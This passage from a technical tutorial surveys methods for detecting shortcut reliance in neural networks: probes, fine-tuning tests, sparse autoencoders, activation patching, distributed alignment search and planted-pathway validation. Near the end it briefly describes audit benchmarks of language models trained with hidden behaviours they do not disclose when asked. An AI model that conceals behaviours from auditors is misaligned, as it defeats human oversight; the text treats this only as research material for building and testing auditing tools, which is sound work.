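where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the transformer on the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They also fine-tuned it on the size of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems, then used a program that searches for a formula to fit its predictions. Five samples of the predictions produced five different formulas, all wrong. One of them, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), doesn't depend on distance at all.

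A simple method that was given the true state recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the examples were sufficient to find the law when the state was known. The five formulas fitted to the transformer's predictions are good evidence that it didn't follow Newton's law, but only weak support for Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that it behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. All five formulas describe the same fine-tuned network, and when no short formula fits a network's predictions, the search may return a different poor fit each time.

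Vafa and colleagues also gave three large language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) whole orbits with ten force values filled in, and asked for the rest. Most of the answers were poor. The prompt didn't mention that the numbers were forces, so the test measured both whether the models knew the law and whether they recognised it.

#### Other domains

The other experiments used the board game Othello and a marker moving along a line with five positions. Pretrained networks predicted legal moves over 99% of the time in Othello and 100% of the time on the line.

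| Network | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM (an older design), untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Pretraining the transformer on Othello didn't improve either score, and it made the network worse at distinguishing boards. Vafa and colleagues found that the copies were more likely to confuse two boards if the same moves were legal on both, which partly explains the result. The D-IB score was 0.46 for these pairs and 0.63 for other pairs of different boards. The training task required only legal moves, so keeping track of anything else would have helped little.

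However, the scores are a poor guide to how well the networks could do on new tasks. The pretrained transformer scored no better than one without pretraining, but after further training it could identify which player had more pieces in 95.6% of positions, compared with 75.4% for the other. It had clearly learned something useful about the board from pretraining.

Vafa and colleagues say that networks with better scores transfer better to new tasks, and report correlations of up to 0.97 without a plus or minus sign. When recalculated from their published tables, the correlations with accuracy have the same sizes but are all negative, so networks with better scores did worse. An untrained network with an extreme score accounts for much of this negative correlation. Among the five pretrained networks alone, the correlations are still between −0.60 and −0.67, but five networks are too few to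 establish a trend.

The scores also depend on the number of examples. Increasing it from 10 to 500 raised the transformer's D-IB in Othello from 0.36 to 0.85 and lowered its R-IB from 0.86 to 0.58. A checker should therefore compare networks only under identical fine-tuning, and give more weight to direct tests such as the force predictions.

### Does fine-tuning measure what the model knew?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning changes the network, so a failure afterwards might come from the fine-tuning. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared fine-tuning with a linear probe on the frozen network, using 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range.

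| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear formula on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on frozen activations | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

The frozen network contained much more information about force than the fine-tuned one could use. Fine-tuning mainly changed the deeper layers, where it weakened the representations of speed and distance but left those of mass intact. Internò and colleagues attribute this to narrow training data, in which every star had the same mass.

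That explanation fits the test on our solar system, which has only one star. It doesn't explain the strange force laws, because Vafa and colleagues based those on thousands of systems with varied masses. The probe's figures may also be somewhat inflated, since Internò and colleagues picked the layer by its results on the same 50 test sets. The formula they recovered from the probe isn't quite Newton's law either, because it contains a 1/r² term plus a leftover term that depends on distance and mass.

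Their simulation of an exploding star shows the opposite mistake. The networks predicted the explosion badly, and frozen probes for its energy had correlations of about 0.2 at best. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71 and cut the average error from 140% to 18%. A tester who saw only the fine-tuned result might wrongly conclude that the original network already encoded the energy. The fine-tuned result was also unstable, with a spread as large as the average error.

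*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) accepts the original finding but argues that the network's design caused it. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. In the released network, Liu and colleagues found that a linear formula could recover the coordinates from the token representations with an R² of only 0.86. Without accurate positions, a network can't calculate distances or forces well. But this measurement covers only the network's first step. Later layers may represent positions more accurately, which would help explain why Internò and colleagues got better results.

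Liu and colleagues then trained small transformers on exact coordinates with some added noise, and varied how many earlier positions each could see.

| Positions visible | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With two positions, the network seems to calculate forces, as Newton did, while with 100 it seems to fit an ellipse to the path, as Kepler did. The ellipse network predicted future positions more accurately, so a developer selecting for accuracy would have chosen it. The table also shows why a single high probe score can mislead. Force and orbit shape are related, so the force is fairly easy to read from a network that appears to work mainly with ellipses, just as S can be read from C in 82% of cases.

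These results come from a simplified setting in which the sun's pull is the same in every system, so the network had to learn how force depends on position but not on mass.

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) gives further evidence against relying on fine-tuning alone. Park trained a network on seven geometry tasks involving 5,075 real cities, identified only by code numbers, and a map of the world appeared in its activations. Park then added 100 invented cities and fine-tuned the network on one task at a time. The network fine-tuned on angles could also use the new cities in the other tasks, but the one fine-tuned on distances could use them only for distances. Both started from the same original network, so the second one's failure on the other tasks doesn't show that the original had no map.

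*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow topic can add a constant shift to a language model's activations. In two models, removing the shift improved predictions on ordinary text, which suggests that the models had overfitted to the topic.

A test based on fine-tuning measures the combined effect of the original network, the new data and the training method. This is appropriate if a hospital plans to fine-tune the system for its own use, but frozen probes and input tests are more relevant if it will use the system unchanged. A checker who fine-tunes should also put an untrained network through the same process to see how much it can learn from the new data alone.

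### When a probe beats the model's answer

A probe sometimes gives better answers than the model it reads. Often the model's output contains the same information, but people or software convert that output into an answer badly. A probe's better answers therefore don't by themselves show that the model has hidden knowledge.

Villuri and colleagues gave small language models 1,200 logical conclusions and asked whether each followed from its premises. Half did, and the other half contained a single change that made them wrong. A model with 0.6 billion parameters answered "yes" every time and so scored 50%. A linear probe on its activations was right 89.8% of the time, tested only on types of argument it hadn't been trained on.

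They then subtracted the model's score for "no" as the next token from its score for "yes". This difference, called the margin, had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.96 for the probe. The model usually gave valid conclusions a higher margin than invalid ones, but every margin was above zero, so it always answered "yes". Replacing zero with a single threshold fitted on other types of argument raised accuracy to 81.0%, which closed more than three quarters of the gap between the model's answers and the probe.

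| Model size | Written answers, accuracy | With a corrected threshold | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 50.0% | 81.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| 4 billion | 93.2% | 92.7% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| 8 billion | 84.8% | 94.2% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

The largest model had a different fault. In 113 cases, its written answer contained neither "yes" nor "no". Reading the margin instead of the written answer avoided this problem.

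For the model with 4 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy was 95.0%. It gave the correct verdict on 52 (63.4%) of the 82 cases that the model got wrong. But it got only about 22 more cases right overall than the model did, so it must have been wrong on about 30 cases that the model got right. Someone who doesn't know in advance which of the model's answers are wrong can expect a gain of about 22 cases, not 52.

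Changing the threshold can't correct every output. When Villuri and colleagues asked for arbitrary letters instead of "yes" and "no", the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 in one version of the prompt, which means it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly but in reverse order.

In a separate task, the smallest model had to judge where an ant would end up after a series of moves. On long paths, the margin had an AUROC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58, both close to chance. On short paths, they had 0.59 and 0.70, a larger advantage for the probe than in any of the logic tests. The rule that most of the information reaches the output therefore has exceptions. Villuri and colleagues tested only artificial tasks and models with up to 8 billion parameters.

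A checker should correct the reading of the output before training a probe:

1. Read the model's scores for the allowed answers directly.
2. Calculate the AUROC of the margin on cases with known answers.
3. Fit a threshold on some of these cases and measure accuracy on the rest.
4. Train a probe, and compare it with the corrected output on the same held-out cases.

| Corrected output | Probe | Likely explanation |
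|---|---|---|
| Good | About as good | Any earlier errors came from the threshold or the answer format |
| Poor | Good | The activations contain information that the output doesn't express |
| Poor | Poor | The tested layers contain little that a linear probe can read |

A good corrected output can still depend on a shortcut. Changing the threshold won't help the S model at the hospital where S is random. If a probe could still read C from the model's activations at that hospital, a developer might be able to repair the model by retraining only its last layer.

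### Searching for unnamed cues with sparse autoencoders

An ordinary probe can only look for a property that someone has named. In Park's words, "linear probing only surfaces what we look for". Sparse autoencoders may help a checker find cues that nobody has named. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large set of features, using only a few at a time. The set may contain between 16,000 and a million features, and many respond to something a person can recognise, such as mentions of living rooms.

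To look for shortcuts, a checker can divide the cases into those with high and low outputs and calculate, for each feature i,

dᵢ = |average of feature i in the high group − its average in the low group|.

A language model can then read texts that strongly activate the highest-ranked features and describe what the texts have in common. Any shared property that shouldn't matter for the task goes on the list of suspected shortcuts.

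Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared these features with simpler methods in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They trained probes on the activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B for 113 yes/no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data. Adding autoencoder features to the available methods changed the choice in 14 tasks, but average test performance fell slightly. The features also didn't meaningfully help when examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. On eight datasets where the test texts differed from the training texts, probes using the features often did worse than an ordinary linear probe.

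These tests are only partly relevant to finding unnamed cues, because the researchers supplied the property to be predicted. The readable descriptions helped identify some irrelevant features, though, such as one that responded to scientific equipment in a probe for the phrase "living room". Removing features that a language model judged less relevant improved AUROC on new kinds of text by 0.02 for that task and by 0.05 for another.

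Kantamneni and colleagues also used the features to look for spurious correlations and other faults in datasets. This seemed promising at first, but simpler methods gave similar results. The researchers cite earlier successes, including a 2024 study in which Marks and colleagues used autoencoder features to find and remove bias in classifiers. They note that each study examined a single example in detail, and that some lacked rigorous comparisons with simpler methods.

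The evidence doesn't justify training an autoencoder just to improve a probe. If one already exists for the model, it is a reasonable source of ideas, especially when nobody knows what the shortcut might be. But an autoencoder trained on general text may have no feature for a local detail such as a hospital's stamp. The checker should first try a method that takes less work, such as reading the cases with the highest and lowest outputs.

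The model may not use a feature found this way. In the two-cue example, the cues usually agree, so a feature for S would rank near the top even for the C model, which doesn't use S. Editing S in the input would reveal the false positive, because the C model's output wouldn't change.

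## Changing internal states to test what the model uses

To test whether a network uses a cue that a probe can read, a checker can change the activations during a run and see whether the output changes. This is most useful for cues that nobody can edit cleanly in the input, such as the style of a doctor's notes or a faint texture in a scan.

Suppose each model in the two-cue example is a network that stores C and S as two activations, each 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". The later layers use only the C activation in the C model, only the S activation in the S model, and both in the third model. The table gives each model's output for a patient with "no" for both cues, before and after the changes described below.

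| What the checker does | C only | S only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.012 |
| Copies in S from a patient with "yes" for S | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Copies in C from a patient with "yes" for C | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Removes S | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Removes C | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

### Activation patching

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a network into another.

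1. Run the network on a source input and store the activations of one component, such as a layer's output at the last token.
2. Run it on a target input and record the output.
3. Run the target input again, overwrite the same component with the stored activations, and let the rest of the network compute as usual.
4. Compare the two outputs for the target.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If replacing a component's activations with those from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" changes the answer to "Paris", that component probably helps the model recall where landmarks are.

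To test for S, the checker should pick a source patient who differs from the target in S but not in C. Random pairs are unsuitable because about 70% of the pairs that differ in S also differ in C. For those pairs, patching a whole layer would transfer both cues, and the output would change whichever one the model used.

The checker needs two control runs. The first patches the target's own activations back into the target. This should change nothing, so any change means the code has a fault. The second patches in activations from another patient whose cues match the target's. The checker should subtract any change this causes from the main result, as with the neutral edit in an input test.

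The network may still use the cue even if a patch has no effect. It may store a second copy of the cue elsewhere, and Makelov and colleagues note that normally inactive components can take over when someone alters another component.

### Removing a direction

A network rarely keeps a cue in a single activation. More often, the cue corresponds to a direction, which is a weighted combination of many activations. To remove it, the checker replaces the amount of activation along that direction with its average:

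h′ = h − (v·h − m) v.

Here h is the list of activations, v is the direction scaled to length 1, v·h is the amount of activation along v, and m is the average of v·h over ordinary cases. Every patient then has the same value for the removed cue, and the part of h at right angles to v does not change.

Removing S leaves the C model unchanged and makes the S model output 0.5 for everyone. Removing S from the model that reads both cues turns it into the C model, which has a worse Brier score at the original hospital but a better one where S is random.

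These predictions require a direction that contains S and nothing else. A common way to find one is to subtract the model's average activations for patients with "no" for S from its average activations for patients with "yes". Because the cues usually agree, this difference contains 0.64 units of C for every unit of S. Removing this direction from the C model lowers the output for a patient with both cues "yes" from 0.90 to 0.64, so a checker would wrongly conclude that the model relies on S. Calculating the averages from equal numbers of cases where the cues agree and where they disagree fixes the problem.

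The control is to remove a random direction along which the activations vary about as much. If that changes the output as much as removing S does, the network may be sensitive to any removal of that size, not to the loss of S in particular. The checker should also train a new probe for S on the altered activations. If the probe can still recover S, the removal was incomplete, and an unchanged output is only weak evidence that the network doesn't use S.

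In 2024, Marks and colleagues used a related method, SHIFT, to repair a classifier that relied on gender when predicting people's professions from their biographies. SHIFT breaks the classifier's activations into sparse autoencoder features. A person then reads descriptions of the influential features and switches off those that shouldn't matter for the task.

SHIFT is historically important because it doesn't need cases where the cues disagree. In the wristband example, a person could switch off a "wristband" feature even though every patient with the symptom wears a wristband. This works only if the autoencoder has separate features for the wristband and the symptom, which is doubtful when the two always occur together. Kantamneni and colleagues' doubts about evidence from single examples also apply to SHIFT.

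### Interchange interventions and distributed alignment search

An interchange intervention uses a patch to test a precise prediction. The checker writes down an algorithm that the network might be following, such as "work out S, then answer according to S", and uses it to predict the answer if the target patient had the source patient's value of S. The checker then sees whether the patched network gives that answer.

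The checker still has to find where the network stores the variable. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks for it by training:

1. Draw many pairs of source and target inputs, and use the algorithm to calculate the answer expected after each swap.
2. Choose a layer, and start with a random set of directions in its activations.
3. For each pair, copy the source's values along those directions into the target's run.
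4. Adjust the directions until the swaps produce the expected answers as often as possible, without changing the network's weights.
5. Measure the share of new pairs for which the network gives the expected answer. This is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

In symbols, the swap in step 3 is

h′ = (I − QᵀQ) h(target) + QᵀQ h(source),

where the rows of Q are the chosen directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The first term keeps everything outside those directions, and the second copies in the source's values along them.

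A high IIA can mislead in the same way as a high probe score. Suppose a checker uses DAS to look for S in the C model. DAS is trained to find a swap that makes the answer match the source patient's S, and swapping C does this in 82% of pairs because the cues usually agree. The search therefore gives an IIA of 82%, compared with 50% for a swap that does nothing, even though the model doesn't use S.

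| Model | IIA for S, ordinary pairs | IIA for S, source patient's cues disagree |
|---|---|---|
| C only | 82% | 0% |
| S only | 100% | 100% |

As with probes, the control is to fit the directions on ordinary pairs and score them separately on pairs where the source patient's cues conflict.

### Predicting errors on unfamiliar data

A checker who knows which internal variable produces a model's correct answers may be able to use that variable's state to predict wrong answers under new conditions, before anyone knows the outcomes. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using five tasks for which earlier research had suggested at least part of the mechanism. They changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't affect the right answer but lowered the model's accuracy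 by 1 to 27 percentage points.

| Task | What the model has to do | Internal variable | Changes to the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | Give the name that appears only once in a sentence | Position of that name | Chinese names; reworded question |
| PriceTag | Say whether a price lies between two limits | Results of the two comparisons | New currency; typing errors |
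| RAVEL | Name the country a city is in | The country | New language; unusual example cities |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | Position of the chosen option | New option labels; a distracting extra option |
| UnlearnHP | Follow an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books | Whether to refuse | Longer passages; reworded question |

Their first method, counterfactual simulation, uses DAS to locate the variable on familiar questions that the model answers correctly. For each new question, it copies the variable's activations into the model's runs on several of those familiar questions. If nearly all the runs then give the answers the algorithm implies, the method predicts that the model's answer to the new question is right.

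For example, suppose the model has picked the first of two names in a new sentence. Copying the position variable from that sentence into a familiar one should make the model pick the first name there too. If this works in only half of the familiar sentences, the model probably didn't compute the position properly in the new one.

The second method, value probing, requires less computation. It trains a linear classifier to recognise the variable's possible values from the activations where DAS located the variable. On a new question, it uses the probability of the most likely value as the predicted chance that the answer is right. An activation that falls between two values therefore lowers that predicted chance.

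Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two kinds of baseline. One was the model's confidence, measured as the probability it gave to the words of its answer. The other was an ordinary probe trained to predict correctness, either from the last token of the prompt or from activations with no known role in the mechanism. They also tried the correctness probe on the causal variable itself. They scored each method by AUROC on test sets in which half of the answers were right.

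On familiar data, the internal variable offered no consistent advantage. Counterfactual simulation scored 0.999 on the name task, compared with 0.935 for the best confidence score. But it scored 0.907 on PriceTag, below the 0.955 of the ordinary probe at the last token, and 0.785 on MMLU, slightly below confidence at 0.810.

The differences were larger after the prompts changed. This table shows one prompt change per task, with the best of four confidence measures and the better version of counterfactual simulation.

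| Change | Confidence | Probe, last token | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names: Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| PriceTag: new currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| RAVEL: unusual example cities | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| MMLU: distracting option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| UnlearnHP: reworded question | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten changed settings, and Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.84% in AUROC over earlier methods. Value probing beat all the baselines in only four settings, and in two of those its lead was within the variation between runs.

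A high IIA didn't guarantee good predictions either. Swapping some early-layer activations strongly affected the answer, but those activations predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model easily computes the variables these activations represent, whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

Counterfactual simulation's main limitation for a checker looking for shortcuts is that it assumes the located mechanism is the right one. It detects when the usual mechanism breaks down, but not when a wrong mechanism runs normally. If it located S in the S model, it would find S working normally at the hospital where S is random, so it would predict a correct answer for every patient even though half the answers would be wrong. It is best suited to tasks where people know how to get the right answer, such as comparing prices, and less suited to diagnosis.

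### Flexible maps that fit any algorithm

DAS looks for variables along straight directions. Networks may also store some information in curved or more complicated patterns. Researchers have therefore considered replacing the directions with a more flexible map, called an alignment map, that converts the activations into new coordinates. The researcher swaps some of these coordinates between runs and converts the result back into activations.

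*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network perfectly to any algorithm, which makes the test meaningless. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations in the tested layers and that the later layers can produce every possible output.

If every input produces its own pattern of activations, a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input from the pattern. It can then compute the answer the algorithm would give after a swap and supply activations that make the network output that answer. In that case, the map carries out the algorithm and the network only outputs the result. For example, such a map could make the C model appear to base its answers on S, as long as the tested layers distinguished patients with different values of S.

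Sutter and colleagues confirmed the problem in experiments. With flexible maps, language models with random weights reached an IIA of 100% on the name task, although they had learned nothing. The researchers also matched the task's algorithm to the smallest Pythia models, which can't solve the task even after training. As training progressed, a simpler map was enough for a perfect match, so the map's complexity may be informative even when the IIA isn't.

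Restricting the map to linear functions avoids this problem, but it assumes that the network stores the variable linearly. If DAS finds nothing, the variable could still be present in another form. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow in exchange for a better match.

A checker can still make an IIA more informative by starting with a single direction, adding more only if necessary, and reporting the IIA for each number of directions. The checker can also run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If the trained network scores 95% and the untrained copy 90%, most of the match comes from the search.

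### Dormant pathways

Even a single linear direction can give the right answer through the wrong mechanism. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny network whose output always equals its input x. It has three hidden activations with the values x, 0 and x, and it computes the output as

0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third.

The first activation varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, because it is zero for every input. The third is the only one that carries the signal from the input to the output.

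Patching from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along a direction that mixes the first two activations equally, changes the target run's hidden activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as the source run's output, even though the patch leaves the third activation, which normally carries the signal, unchanged. The difference in the disconnected first activation determines the size of the patch, and the dormant second activation changes the output.

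Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an older language model. They used unfinished sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that one of the model's MLP layers contributed very little to this task. This layer has 3,072 activations but passes on only 768 numbers, so changes along at least three quarters of its dimensions don't affect anything later in the network.

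They used DAS to find one direction in the MLP layer and another in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. They then repeated each patch using only the part of the direction that could affect later computation.

| Activations patched | Average loss of preference for the right name | Answers that change to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
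| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, connected part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, connected part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A loss above 100% means that the model scores the wrong name higher on average. Patching the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the right answer, while patching one direction within it weakened the right answer by almost half. Removing the disconnected part eliminated most of that effect, as expected if the patch was activating a dormant pathway. The direction in the residual stream passed the same test, keeping nearly all of its effect.

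Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and see such cases as facts about how networks represent information. They also argue that the test is unreliable, because in the tiny network even the third activation fails it, although that activation plainly carries the signal. When they keep only the connected part of that direction, the patched output is 1.8 instead of 5.

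Their calculation uses the connected part at its reduced length. Scaling it back to length 1, as a standard patch requires, makes the output 5 again, but the same happens with the illusory direction, so the test still doesn't distinguish the two. At the reduced length, the illusory direction even does better than the genuine one, with an output of 2.6. Because the tiny network has only one output, we can't tell from it whether the test works. The GPT-2 results are more informative because the test clearly distinguished the two directions there.

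Wu and colleagues also consider an IIA of 4% a failure to find anything, compared with the 70% they measured in the residual stream. They point out that a 50% loss of preference can be a very small change. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference has halved but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues address this kind of objection in their paper by noting that several components often share a task, so three components that each removed half of the preference would together change the answer.

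Wu and colleagues are more clearly right about another experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts. A direction fitted to a single pair only has to reproduce one answer, so it provides little evidence about how the model recalls facts in general. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many pairs and testing on others.

The disagreement matters less if the checker is clear about what they are claiming. They may not mind using a dormant pathway if they only want to control the model's output, but to show what the model relies on in ordinary use, they have to rule out that the change worked through such a pathway.

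### Planted pathways

In an ordinary network, nobody knows for certain which successful interventions used the wrong mechanism. In a September 2026 preprint, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen solved this problem by adding hidden pathways to four language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. These pathways stay inactive on every ordinary prompt in the study, unlike a planted shortcut, which a model uses on ordinary data.

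Each pathway unit measured activity in a later layer along a direction and switched on only if that activity exceeded its highest level on the ordinary prompts. It could then push the model's answer one way or the other. Some pathways were new units, while others acted through one or 64 existing neurons. In the hardest version, a pathway acted through 128 neurons and kept each within its normal range, so only the combination was unusual.

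Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions, including patches, distributed alignment search (DAS) and changes along the average difference between two classes. The model had to choose between "he" and "she" in one task and between "is" and "are" in the other. After each successful intervention, they switched the planted pathways off. If the answer flipped back, the intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

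#### Distance from normal activations

Two measures of how much overwritten activations differ from those in ordinary runs did poorly at detecting these false successes. One used the distance to the nearest normal activation, and the other used the distance from the local pattern of normal activations. Their AUROCs were between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task, which is worse than chance, and no higher than 0.62 on the other task.

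The false successes therefore tended to look more normal than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, typical-looking change alter the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger one. An anomaly detector at the patch site could lead a checker to trust the wrong results.

#### Clamping later activity

Their own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), looks at what happens after the patch. It records each later neuron's range in ordinary runs that end in the same answer, ignoring the most extreme 0.1% at each end. It then repeats the intervention and forces every later neuron to stay within its range. The score is

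HPC = (margin after the intervention − margin with clamping) / typical margin,

with negative values set to zero. The margin is how strongly the model favours its chosen answer over the other one, measured in log-odds. If an intervention gives a margin of 4, clamping reduces it to 1, and the typical margin is 3, the score is 1. A high score means that the answer depended on activity outside the normal range.

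The table gives the AUROC for identifying false successes. The last column is for a version of the test that first moves each layer's activations to the nearest normal combination.

| Model | Single neurons leave their range | All stay in range: pronouns, verbs | In range, with the extra step: pronouns, verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.83–1.00 | 0.54, 0.94 | 0.57, 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.82–0.93 | 0.70, 0.65 | 0.85, 0.83 |
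| Pythia-6.9B | 0.82–0.92 | 0.59, 0.65 | 0.73, 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89–0.96 | 0.39, 0.63 | 0.48, 0.85 |

Clamping worked well when individual neurons left their normal ranges. Liu and Chen treat this result as a sanity check because the test is designed to detect out-of-range neurons. When every neuron stayed in range, the basic test often performed close to chance. The extra step helped in most of the larger models, but no version of the test was reliable for pronouns in GPT-2 or Qwen.

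Even the good scores are somewhat uncertain. They are averages over separate configurations, and pooling all the interventions on GPT-2's pronoun task lowers them to between 0.68 and 0.77. Repeating one configuration on different hardware changed the clamping test's AUROC from 0.86 to 0.76 and the number of false successes from 246 to 66.

#### DAS and hidden pathways

DAS was especially likely to use the planted pathways because it searches for whatever produces the expected answer. On the pronoun task, when the pathways pushed single neurons out of range, 81–100% of DAS's successes depended mainly on those pathways. On the verb task in GPT-2, where the natural signal was stronger, the share was at most 7%, but it reached 76% in Qwen.

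Liu and Chen then added a penalty for unusual activity in later layers. On the pronoun task in GPT-2, this cut the share of DAS successes that depended on out-of-range pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, and DAS still succeeded in 87–89% of cases. The penalty didn't prevent this dependence when they barred DAS from the directions that carried the genuine signal. DAS succeeded less often, but at least 92% of its remaining successes still depended on out-of-range pathways.

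These results show that false successes can happen, but they don't measure how common they are. In the original models, which had no planted pathways, at most 0.8% of the successes of standard interventions had an HPC above 1. The exception was Qwen when DAS was barred from the most obvious directions, where 49 of 154 successes on the verb task scored above 1. Liu and Chen call these candidate false successes, since nobody knows the true mechanism and later layers may have reacted to the clamping itself. The low rates elsewhere are only partly reassuring, because the same threshold caught at most 2.6% of the false successes that used in-range pathways.

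### A checklist for accepting an internal result

Before accepting that a model relies on a cue because of an internal intervention, a checker should be able to answer yes to each of these questions:

1. **Is the claim about ordinary use?** Showing that a direction can control the output is a weaker result.
2. **Do the test cases separate the cues?** The source and target should differ in the suspected cue alone, or the results should include a separate score for cases where the cues disagree.
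3. **Did the intervention work on new pairs?** The pairs used to find a direction can't also test it.
4. **Did the control runs behave as expected?** Patching an input into itself should change nothing, and matched patients or random directions should have much smaller effects than the main test.
5. **Is the map simple?** It should be linear, with few directions, and it should fit the trained network much better than an untrained copy.
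6. **Does the effect survive without the disconnected part of the direction?** If most of it disappears, the patch may be using a dormant pathway.
7. **Does the effect survive clamping?** Passing this test rules out only pathways that push single neurons out of range.
8. **Does changing the input agree?** If the checker can edit the cue in the input, the output should move in the same direction. A strong internal effect with no effect from the input suggests a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

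## Validating the detectors and running them in deployment

If a detector reports no shortcut, the model may be sound or the detector may have missed one. A checker can't judge which is more likely without knowing the detector's power, meaning the share of real shortcuts it finds. To measure power, the checker can plant shortcuts in test copies of the model and count how many the detector catches.

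### Testing a detector on planted shortcuts

1. Choose cues of several kinds, such as a stamp, a change in brightness and a phrase in the notes. Vary their strength, for example by making them agree with the outcome in 70%, 80% or 90% of cases.
2. Train a copy of the model on each version of the data.
3. Train about as many clean copies on data where the same cues appear at random and so don't predict the outcome.
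4. Flip each cue in the input to confirm that the planted copies rely on it and the clean copies don't.
5. Shuffle the copies and give them to someone who knows neither the cues nor which copies are clean.
6. Report the share of planted copies caught, for each kind and strength of cue, and the share of clean copies that set off an alarm.

Step 4 matters because a model might not use a cue in its training data. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes a test with five planted correlations. The models learned only four of them as shortcuts, and the detection method clearly identified three of those four. For the other, the sound of wind, it pointed only to "a continuous sound". The method raised no false alarms, but four shortcuts are too few to estimate its power precisely, since the 95% interval for three out of four runs from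 19% to 99%.

Larger tests also leave a lot of uncertainty. If a detector catches 18 of 20 planted copies, the confidence interval for its detection rate is about 68% to 99%. If none of 20 clean copies sets off an alarm, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%. The overall detection rate can also hide a failure on one kind of cue. If the two missed copies were the only ones with a brightness cue, the detector may be unable to find brightness cues at all.

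How researchers train the copies affects how well detection tools work on them. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it doesn't disclose when asked. An automated investigator found the behaviours more easily in models trained on synthetic documents than in models trained on demonstrations. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a correlation of 0.76 between how much general knowledge a copy had kept and how well one auditing tool worked on it. Test copies should therefore match the real model's ordinary performance as closely as possible.

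Natural shortcuts may be harder to find than planted ones. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) tests an audit that separates genuine signs of quality from incidental ones. The audit caught both planted cues and wrongly flagged none of 112 genuine criteria. But its statistical tests flagged only 6 of 68 incidental criteria already on record, and a blind review of what the criteria meant had to catch the others. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) likewise says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with implanted behaviours will help with natural ones. A checker can also test the detector on some natural shortcuts confirmed in earlier models, and should otherwise assume that the measured power is an overestimate.

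### What an alarm or a silence means

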